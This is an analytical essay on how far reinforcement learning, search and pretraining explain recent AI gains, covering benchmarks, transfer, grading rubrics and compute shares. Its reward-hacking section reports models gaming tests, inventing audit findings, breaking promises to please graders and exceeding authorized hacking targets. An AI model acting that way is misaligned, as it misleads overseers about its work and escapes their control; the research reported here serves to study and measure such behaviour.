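If more training can replace search, developers might eventually need less search. To measure this trade-off, Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and varied how much the networks searched during play. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times more training compute reduced the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

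Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He suggested that search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play in all of them.

The better choice therefore depends on how often people will use the model. Suppose training costs 1 million units and each answer costs 10. Ten times more training would raise the first cost to 10 million and, at Jones's rate, cut the cost of an answer to 0.67:

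| Number of answers | Total cost with more search | Total cost with more training |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 million | 10.1 million |
| 10 million | 101 million | 16.7 million |

A company with a billion users has a strong reason to train its model to reason well, but if it is trying to settle a single famous conjecture, running a very long search with its existing model makes more sense.

The trade-off between training and inference compute is less certain for language models. The figures Ord used imply that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute can replace about a 32-fold increase in inference compute. His reading of OpenAI's o1 charts implies that a tenfold increase in RL compute can replace only about a 3.5-fold increase in inference compute. These ratios are rough guides at best, because they come from different models and tests, and because RL also changes how well a model uses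 long reasoning.

Even far more search sometimes can't make up for weak training. The final version of AlphaProof solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per attempt. Earlier versions solved fewer even with much larger searches, possibly because their weaker networks almost never suggested a tactic that the proof needed.

There is strong evidence that search helps in the broad sense of trying alternatives, checking them and going back, and RL has already taught models to do much of this in their own reasoning. There is also good evidence for explicit search on problems that justify a lot of compute and have a reliable check, such as formal proofs and programs with a measurable score. The evidence is much weaker for using an AlphaGo-style tree search, guided by value estimates, with a general-purpose model. Hassabis may yet be right that MCTS will contribute,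 but the mathematical results of 2026 don't show that he is, because teams of agents and long reasoning could explain them just as well.

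## Whether training on checkable tasks carries over to other work

A proof checker or a set of software tests can score a million attempts for very little money, but most paid work has no automatic check. If RL improves a model only at tasks a program can score, developers could get models that are excellent at mathematics and programming but not much better than before at running a project or advising a client. The larger hopes for RL environments depend on the training also improving models at work that a program can't score.

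### Why a check is not enough

Trials and elections fail the test that Patel set in his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, because nobody can replay them. Replaying a task shows which action made the difference. If a new opening statement raised a lawyer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, detecting the improvement reliably would take about 1,500 trials with each version of the statement, all with the same evidence and similar juries.

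People need far fewer attempts than models do because they learn more from each one. The laboratories are betting that skills learned from replayable tasks will carry over to other work even though models need more attempts. Patel suggested that, if they are right, a model trained this way and placed in Texas in 1948 could give Lyndon Johnson better advice on winning his Senate seat than Johnson could come up with himself, and that it could build SpaceX if given $100 million in 2002.

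People who train models take the worry seriously. In September, Patel asked his three guests what technical problem might prevent superintelligence by 2036. Millidge said models might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment but still fall short in the real world. He thought this unlikely, because RL already generalizes to some extent in practice. Schulman added that models have weaker judgment than people and can't check their own work well enough. He has seen people greet each new model as AGI, then find that it "starts to feel dumb after a month or so".

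### Computer use and GPT-6 Astra

Patel's main evidence was that models had improved much more slowly at using websites and applications than at coding. By June, this was only partly true. In March, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% on OSWorld-Verified, a desktop navigation test on which people score 72.4%, according to Future Humanism (2026).

Longer tasks were much harder for agents. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. The best system in the paper completed 20.6% of them, according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). *OSWorld2.0* reports that agents lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. These were greater difficulties than clicking and typing.

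OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks (partial score) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |

In OpenAI's simulations, Astra also took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for Sol. These are large improvements for one generation, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had already reached 70.2% on the OSWorld tasks. OSWorld scores include partial credit, so an agent that passed seven of ten equally weighted checkpoints in every task would score 70% without completing any task.

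Dwarkesh Patel expected computer use to improve faster once developers had good copies of common applications, so faster progress doesn't refute him. Many of those copies already existed. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reported in January that a cloned website often cost about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds to train ChatGPT Agent. (This Patel is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis.) At that price, three hundred sites would cost $6 million, which a large laboratory can easily afford, and the sites can be reused for later models. Other suppliers had built copies of Slack, Gmail and Salesforce.

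Coding still had an advantage because developers can build its environments automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a pipeline that turned 21,336 of 450,000 proposed changes to public code into tasks. Each task comes with tests that fail before the correct change and pass after it. Websites offer no comparable archive of finished tasks with their own tests.

Simulated applications probably helped Astra, given how many OpenAI had bought, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. OpenAI credits "targeted training for professional environments" along with advances in pretraining, RL and alignment, but doesn't say what those environments were. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes RL only in general terms. Better pretraining, which OpenAI lists among the "big bets" behind Astra, is a serious alternative explanation. It fits the 16-point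 gain on ScreenSpot-Pro well, because a model could learn to recognize buttons and menus from more or better images.

The scores are also weak evidence that skills learned on copies of software carry over to the real thing, because OSWorld 2.0 is itself a set of copies. It has 31 self-hosted websites alongside its desktop applications, and OpenAI used the part that works offline. Real websites change without notice, and some block agents, as Amazon did with ChatGPT Agent.

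### Grading work that has no exact answer

Developers can also extend RL by accepting less exact checks. One common method is a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for advice on ending a lease early, with 4 points for the correct notice period, 3 for spotting the penalty clause, 2 for telling the client to get the landlord's agreement in writing, and 1 for clear layout. A second model, the grader, scores each answer against the rubric. An answer that misses only the penalty clause gets 7 of the 10 points, for a reward of 0.7.

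With partial credit, a group of imperfect answers rarely receives identical rewards, so GRPO usually has something to reinforce. But a rubric can't cover everything. If the lawyer didn't think to subtract points for invented court decisions, an answer that cites three of them can still score 10 out of 10, and RL will reinforce the inventions along with the good advice.

According to Kourabi and Patel, laboratories hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals to design tasks, write model solutions and draft rubrics. Some companies are trying to have models write the rubrics instead. Developers can also train a reward model on people's preferences, as in RLHF, though DeepSeek used this kind of model only in the last 400 steps of R1's training.

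Simulated workplaces make both the task and the scoring more realistic. A developer can connect copies of Slack, a browser and a code editor, give the agent a feature to build, and then change the request halfway through over Slack. The agent then practices handling information that arrives mid-task, which was one of the weaknesses OSWorld 2.0 found in agents.

Model graders can work well, but much depends on their design. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. At first they scored each investigation separately, and Haiku learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, which was harder to exploit. They also had to include models without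 hidden bad behavior, because otherwise Haiku raised too many false alarms.

With these changes, Haiku's score for audit quality reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Its investigations also became more realistic, although the reward didn't measure realism separately. This is encouraging evidence that RL can improve work that requires judgment. However, Rosu and Wang had planted the bad behavior themselves, so they knew what a good investigation should find. A developer training a model to give business advice usually has no known answer to compare against.

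### How far the skills spread

A clean test of transfer would compare a base model's performance in law, medicine and management before and after RL on mathematics and code alone. Product releases can't provide this comparison because developers change the pretraining, the data and the RL tasks at once.

Progress between Sol and Astra was uneven. The score on Terminal-Bench Science rose from 22.4% to 64.6%, while the score on LifeSciBench, a life sciences test, rose only from 59.9% to 60.3%, and the score on OpenAI's internal design tasks rose from 47.4% to 50.0%. This looks more like the result of training on particular kinds of work than a general rise in ability. But the score on DeepSWE, a coding test, also rose only slightly, from 72.7% to 74.1%, so whether a program can check the work doesn't fully explain which scores rose most.

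Laboratories also buy spreadsheet environments, which they would not need if training on code made a model equally good at spreadsheets. Kourabi and Patel attribute companies' advertised gains in Excel and PowerPoint directly to more RL, and Rane told Kantrowitz that models were diverging as laboratories concentrated on different markets. This is good evidence that transfer is incomplete but only weak evidence that it is small, because a developer might pay for targeted practice even if most of the skill had already carried over.

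Controlled experiments have mostly tested whether training carries over to work much closer to the training tasks. After training, Rosu and Wang's auditor did well with a different kind of target model and different software around the auditor. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, training an agent to use a search tool neither improved nor worsened its performance in mathematics.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines when an agent will drop a familiar habit, which it often has to do in a new job. In its games, a key usually works, but sometimes the agent should switch to a hammer. When the agents sometimes tried both, RL moved them toward the better choice, and on problems outside the training set it closed 74% to 95% of the gap between the base model and the best possible policy. When the agents very rarely tried the hammer, they did worse than with no RL, because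 RL kept rewarding the key. It cut the base model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, so a probability of 0.4% would fall to between 0.2% and 0.3%.

An agent trained this way could do very well on ordinary cases while becoming less likely to handle unusual ones correctly. Developers can reduce the problem by adding more unusual cases to training, but only if they can think of them in advance.

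The best evidence that a frontier model can cope with something new comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software around the model and 62.7% with the ARC Prize organizers' standard setup for every company, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI says its changes better match real use and don't specifically target this test. Even the lower score shows that Astra can work out unfamiliar rules within a session. But these games give quick feedback on every action and have a definite solution, so they are more like a coding task than an election.

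### From short tasks to long ones

Amodei said that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. In response, Patel asked how practice at office tasks would prepare a model to build a business from scratch if skills don't carry over from short tasks to long ones.

Models have since become much better at using long contexts. In one test, OpenAI hides eight similar items in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce a particular one. With 512,000 to a million tokens, Sol scored 73.8% and Astra 96.3%. That largely removes the weakness Amodei described, at least for finding information. But working toward a goal for weeks also requires the model to notice that an early decision was wrong and revise everything that depended on it.

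Controlled evidence on longer work is limited. *Select and Improve* uses chains of up to five algebra problems, which are far shorter than a week-long project. Progress on long tasks may also come from the software around the model. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can now keep notes and search its earlier work when its context fills up, so it depends less on a very long context or on a skill learned in short tasks.

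### Reward hacking and reward seeking

RL can also teach a model behavior that the developer never meant to reward, including reward hacking. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives everyday examples, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers, or playing down problems in a report. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to.

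Reward seeking means working out what would score well and acting on that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking and explains that a model can do either without the other. The program that earned points in a boat-racing game by spinning in circles was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of reward. A language model that avoids cheating only because it expects the grader to notice is seeking reward while behaving as intended.

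Reward seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that tries to help its user, as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The team took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

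| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. Later versions also tended to follow the grader's preferences more across 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

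*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect, so RL doesn't always produce it. The difference might come from the amount of RL, the kinds of task or the model itself, but two models are too few to tell.

An equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, helps explain how RL can spread a trait that nobody rewarded:

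Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here *z* is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, *w* is the weight that training gives the answer, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, *Cov*, is positive if answers with the trait tend to get more weight. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five good and five bad. Four of the good answers and one of the bad ones sound very confident, so half the answers do. If training gives each good answer twice the weight of a bad one, the average weight is 1.5 and the covariance is 0.15. The share of confident answers rises by 0.15/1.5, or 10 percentage points, from 50% to 60%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this kind of prediction in a small simulation with GRPO. A trait that had no effect on the reward became more common when it was correlated with good answers and less common when it was correlated with bad ones.

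Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that variety is one such pressure, with more varied RL making reward seeking more likely. This may be because variety limits how often a trick specific to one environment can be reinforced. If a developer runs 10,000 attempts in a single environment, such a trick can be reinforced in all of them. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over 1,000 environments, each such trick can be reinforced in only ten, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in every environment.

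In the toy model, even a very rare habit of reward seeking could come to dominate if the training was varied enough. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also works in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Variety should therefore favor every widely useful skill, including the general problem-solving that laboratories hope to produce. But it can also favor reward seeking, so adding environments is not enough to produce general problem-solving without reward seeking.

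### Why reward seeking could limit transfer

A model that has learned to satisfy graders has no clear target when nobody is grading. If the grader is unreliable, the model will aim for what looks right. For example, a company might ask an agent whether to enter a new market and be unable to judge the advice for three years. An agent rewarded for persuasive-looking reports might leave out the evidence against its recommendation, because similar omissions raised its score in training. Developers most need training to carry over to work like this, since they can't train on it directly.

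More training environments may not correct the problem. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly predicts what each grader will score highly receives full reward, so training has nothing to penalize. Such a model may also do well on safety tests for the same reason.

So far this has not stopped models from becoming more useful, and developers can train against some of the symptoms. In a test with difficult or impossible hacking tasks, Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI has cautioned that passing its tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than Sol's.

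Good habits learned through RL can carry over too. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the improvement carried over to subjects outside the training set and to other safety tests. The results were much weaker with other models, which Samyani and Jozdien think may have needed better training data or had less room to improve. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that models will end up with the motives it describes, partly because developers can use inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means openly permitting an exploit during training, so that a model that uses it isn't learning to disobey. Højmark and colleagues consider it only a partial remedy.

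### Where transfer has been shown

The evidence for transfer is strongest close to the training tasks and becomes much weaker with distance:

| Kind of work | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| New problems of a familiar type | Shown in small experiments, except where success needs an action the model almost never tries |
| A familiar job with different tools around the model | Shown for Rosu and Wang's auditor |
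| Unfamiliar games with clear feedback | Shown for Astra, though its score depends heavily on the setup |
| Long tasks on a computer | Improving quickly, but the contribution of transfer is disputed |
| Law, medicine or design, after RL on mathematics and code | Disputed, with uneven gains and no clean comparison between released models |
| Honest work when nobody can check it | Disputed, with opposite results for o3 and Olmo 3 |
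| Winning trials and elections, or building a company | Untested |

A company can make a good deal of progress toward the last row without settling the question. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, reported that Astra was much better than Sol at complex legal tasks, including spotting unsupported assumptions. A developer can replay tasks like drafting and reviewing documents and score them with a rubric. But to find out whether the better documents win more cases, a law firm would have to use them in real trials and wait for the verdicts.

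## What has driven the gains in released models since 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

The match is loose, since April 2024 is five months before OpenAI announced o1. Epoch AI also cites a benchmark of how long a task a model can complete, from METR, an organization that tests AI models. Progress on it sped up by only 40%, starting in October 2024. Base models, training data and inference compute were all changing in the same years, so timing alone can't show how much RL contributed. Products whose developers kept the old base model and changed only the later training are much better evidence.

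### Products that kept the same base model

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is still the public example that best isolates the effect of RL. DeepSeek applied only RL to a finished base model, and accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero was a research model, and commercial releases usually change several things at once.

OpenAI is the most important commercial case. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel wrote that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o. In their account, post-training (everything after pretraining), and RL in particular, drove all of OpenAI's gains for 18 months. They didn't say how they knew. Data that OpenAI published ten months later fits the claim, because its base models got only slightly better at predicting text between 2022 and 2025. But the data doesn't establish that these products shared a base model.

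Even if they did, RL wouldn't account for all of the gains. Kourabi and Patel also report that OpenAI feeds data from its various training programs back into midtraining, which broadly improves its models. The reasoning models also used far more inference compute than GPT-4o did. If the claim about the base model is right, OpenAI kept up with its competitors for more than a year without better pretraining.

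Cursor built Composer 1.5 on the same pretrained model as the previous version and scaled up RL 20-fold, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's announcement. The agency Digital Applied reports that this post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. Scores on Cursor's internal benchmark kept rising with more RL, most of all on hard tasks, and showed no sign of leveling off. However, Composer 1.5 also began to write out its reasoning before acting, so some of the gain depends on extra inference compute.

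Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Before applying RL, Cursor pretrained Kimi further on a large collection of code, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, so RL doesn't explain the whole difference between Kimi and Composer. Comparing Composer 2 with 2.5 is a better way to judge RL's effect. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to harder tasks, 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and a new way of correcting mistakes.

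Cursor made some of the synthetic tasks by having an agent delete a feature from a working program. The model in training has to rebuild the feature, and the program's existing tests check the result. Cursor needed the new tasks because the model had begun to solve most of the old ones, so the supply of suitable tasks mattered as well as the amount of compute.

The new correction method addresses a weakness of training on a single final reward. If an agent makes hundreds of tool calls and one of them names a tool that doesn't exist, the mistake hardly affects the final score. Cursor inserts a reminder at that point, listing the tools that do exist, and trains the model to choose as it would have with the reminder. This is close to the on-policy self-distillation that Patel hopes will let models learn on the job. Cursor uses the method alongside RL and calls it targeted RL, but the signal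 comes from a hint rather than a reward, so a strict accounting would list it separately from RL.

Cursor has also trained Composer 1.5 on its users' reactions and saw small gains in real work rather than on a benchmark. daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* reports that the model's edits survived 2.28% more often afterwards and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

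Cursor is now going beyond RL by training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Rush gives one reason in *A technical report on Composer 2*: the better Cursor's base models became at predicting text, the better they performed after RL. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in chess experiments at a much smaller scale.

### How much compute goes to RL

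Few developers say how they divide their compute between pretraining and post-training, so outsiders have to estimate the split for the others. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. In December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 technical report gave a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run RL for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. Digital Applied (2026) relays an estimate by the training company DataCamp that Cursor's own post-training made up about 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, which would be between five and six times the compute used to pretrain the base model.

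Xiaomi published the cost of its RL, which allows a rough estimate for a large open model from 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert training operations into dollars using the speed of a chip, the share of that speed a developer achieves, and the rental price. Xiaomi's larger model has 42 billion active parameters, and pretraining takes about six operations per active parameter per token. If Xiaomi used 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, that makes

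6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

At the range of prices and efficiencies that Denain and Wu consider, pretraining would cost between $9 million and $43 million. The $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on RL would be 6% to 29% of that.

| Model | Compared with pretraining | What the figure covers | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and o3 (2024–25) | A small share of total training cost | RL | Inference by Epoch AI |
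| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | 3.75% | RL | Calculation by Khatri and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Probably under 5% at launch | Post-training | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About equal | RL | Disclosed by xAI, without exact figures |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Over 10% | Post-training | Disclosed by DeepSeek |
| Alibaba's Qwen models (January 2026) | About 5% | Post-training | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
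| Composer 1.5 (early 2026) | Over 100% | Post-training | Cursor's claim, relayed by Digital Applied |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | About 570% | Cursor's post-training, possibly with its extra pretraining | DataCamp's estimate, relayed by Digital Applied |
| MiMo-V2.6, larger model (2026) | 6% to 29% | RL | Inferred from Xiaomi's RL cost and an assumed 30 trillion tokens |

The share of compute DeepSeek used for RL clearly grew during 2025, but the share varied across the industry. Cursor's ratios of RL to pretraining compute are high partly because another company did the pretraining. A ratio can also be high without much RL if the model is small, because its pretraining took little compute.

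The units also differ. Denain and Wu assume that developers use their chips less efficiently in RL than in pretraining. Suppose a developer gets 25% of a chip's full speed in pretraining and 10% in RL. An RL run with a tenth as many operations as pretraining would then cost a quarter as much, so the same model could correctly appear in the table as 10% if measured in operations or 25% if measured in cost.

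All these figures also leave out most of what a laboratory spends developing a model. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which about 10% went to the final training runs of released models. The share was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, another Chinese developer. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of that was research on RL.

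A training stage's share of compute is also a poor guide to how much it contributed to the gains. R1-Zero's RL used less than a twenty-fifth as much compute as the pretraining before it and raised the AIME score fivefold, but the same RL would have achieved almost nothing without that pretraining.

### Base models improved much faster in 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, gives pretraining most of the credit for these gains. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the many methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a huge body of data. As evidence, he published OpenAI's own measurements of how well its base models predict text they haven't seen.

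The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and OpenAI's models have since gone below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the correct token rose from 40% to 47%.

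Most of the recent fall in log-perplexity happened quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results of 13 OpenAI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

RL can't have produced this improvement directly, because the measure describes the model before RL begins, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve in response to OpenAI's, and it also falls over time. Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's data as confirmation of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, and he seems to be right. The quiet retirement of GPT-4.5 now looks more like a pause, though Ord had read it as a possible sign that more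 pretraining helped little.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement in products this explains. OpenAI tests its base models on code from its own codebase, so the curve may not describe their progress in law or medicine. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure also excludes whatever a model gains by reasoning at length. RL could make a model far better at mathematics without changing its position on the chart. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI links its mathematical breakthroughs to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. But OpenAI also trains its models with RL, so a breakthrough at that level of pretraining could equally come from good RL on a better base model.

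In February 2026, Epoch AI noted that models also appeared to be getting exponentially better at solving problems without writing out any reasoning, in a single forward pass (one run of the network, which produces one token). Epoch AI did not think RL was driving this trend, and suggested that the trend might depend on larger models.

In its launch statement for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, OpenAI credited pretraining, RL and alignment, which fits a mixture of causes, but didn't rank them. The architecture may have changed too. Latent Space described Astra as "lightly looped", citing a post by Raschka. A looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once before it predicts a token, so it does more computation per token without needing more weights. If the description is accurate, some of Astra's gains may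 come from neither RL nor more text. OpenAI's Aidan Clark said the company used more than 100,000 GPUs to train Astra, as Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* reports, but that total doesn't show how OpenAI divided them between pretraining and RL.

Other companies had relied on larger base models for longer. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a good deal from scaling up pretraining. They thought Google's post-training for Gemini 3 was still small compared with other laboratories', though larger than for Gemini 2.5. If they are right about Google and OpenAI, the two companies competed at the frontier in 2025 by nearly opposite methods, which is a strong reason to doubt that the whole industry had one main source of progress.

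### Reasoning data before RL

Dividing the credit between pretraining and RL omits midtraining, the stage between them. Millidge estimates that midtraining on synthetic reasoning takes a model about 80% of the way to its final ability. If that holds widely, most of the gain that might be credited to RL comes from midtraining. For example, if a base model scores 20% on a test, 68% after midtraining and 80% after RL, a developer who compared the model just before and after RL would credit RL with 12 of the 60 points gained.

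R1-Zero shows that a model can gain a lot from RL without this kind of midtraining. But when a developer does use midtraining, RL has less left to add. The 12 points measure what RL added to that model, and the same RL might have added 40 points if it had come before midtraining.

Some of Millidge's 80% may also come from RL on earlier models. Kourabi and Patel report that labs keep records of earlier attempts in RL environments and use them in later training, including midtraining, but no one has published figures on how much these records contribute.

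### AI help with research at Anthropic

AI can also speed up progress by helping researchers improve every stage of training. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

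The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's central estimate is a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

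To arrive at this 80%, METR separated the work of AI from other influences on the pace of research, but did not divide the gains between pretraining and RL. If a Claude agent finds a better mixture of text for pretraining, the improvement counts toward both AI's share and pretraining's. The agent probably owes much of its coding skill to RL, so RL could be behind some of the progress in pretraining.

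*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, offers an explanation that gives RL a much more direct role. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale RL a year later. Nobody credited OpenAI's jump to AI assistance, since the agents of 2024 were too weak to provide much.

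This is a serious alternative, and it is consistent with METR's own doubts about late 2025. It explains the rest of 2026 less well, because by then AI agents were doing far more research, and METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the acceleration that continues now. A delayed jump from RL followed by growing help from AI would be consistent with both explanations.

A larger base model might also explain part of the change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and saw a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new and larger family of models, followed by progress at about 1.6 times the earlier rate. This is one commenter's reading of a few data points, but a larger model could plausibly produce such a jump.

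The size of AI's share also depends on how one counts research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labor here includes work by AI. If labor and research compute both grow 1.9-fold, progress becomes 1.9 times as fast. Growth in labor alone would make it only about 1.42 times as fast (1.9^0.55), which is less than half of the increase. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, so labor and compute are likely to grow together. AI arguably deserves some credit for the added compute too, if Anthropic bought it because AI had made compute more useful.

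The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites OpenAI data showing that researchers' use of AI coding tools rose about tenfold after July while the number of experiments per researcher barely grew. If AI help had doubled the pace at Anthropic, a similar effect should be visible at OpenAI. But experiments can improve without increasing in number, and OpenAI's base models did begin to improve much faster in 2026. AI help, more computing power and a new architecture are all possible reasons.

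### Which gains belong to RL

RL best explains the models' ability to reason at length and correct themselves, because R1-Zero acquired most of that ability from RL without any change to its base model. RL probably also drove much of OpenAI's progress from o1 to GPT-5, though that judgment depends heavily on an unconfirmed report about the base model. Cursor's results show that a coding product can keep improving with much more RL than DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

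There is no good basis for estimating what percentage of the 2026 gains came from RL, because base models, midtraining data and possibly architectures improved at the same time, and each affects how much RL can add. OpenAI's loss data has made the claim that RL alone drives the frontier harder to defend than it was in January 2026.

Much of the evidence that could narrow this down is inside the laboratories. Anthropic showed METR measurements of its pretraining and RL, and of the training compute in each area, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The reason is understandable, but because of the redactions, outsiders can't check METR's reasoning or use the data to answer a different question.

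The companies also publish more about pretraining than about RL. Pachocki and Kaplan released their pretraining curves because they want laboratories to consider using the measure to pace AI development. Those curves let the public follow pretraining progress at two leading companies over several years. OpenAI has released no comparable record of its RL runs from GPT-3.5 to Astra, and its best-known RL curves still date from o1 and o3. For RL, the public has to rely on a few old charts, open models and what companies choose to say at a launch.

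## How the forecasts can be checked

The forecast that "RL and search will drive the next advances" is too vague to check, even with full access to the laboratories' records. "Drive" might mean that RL accounts for most of an improvement, or only that the improvement would have been impossible without it. An "advance" could be a higher benchmark score, a new theorem or a product that people pay for. "Search" could mean a tree search, a team of agents, or a model that revises its approach partway through an answer. "Next" sets no deadline, and forecasts by named people can have the same problem. In March 2026 Hassabis called a combination that includes AlphaGo's search and planning "critical for AGI" without saying when AGI would arrive, so no single year's events could prove him wrong.

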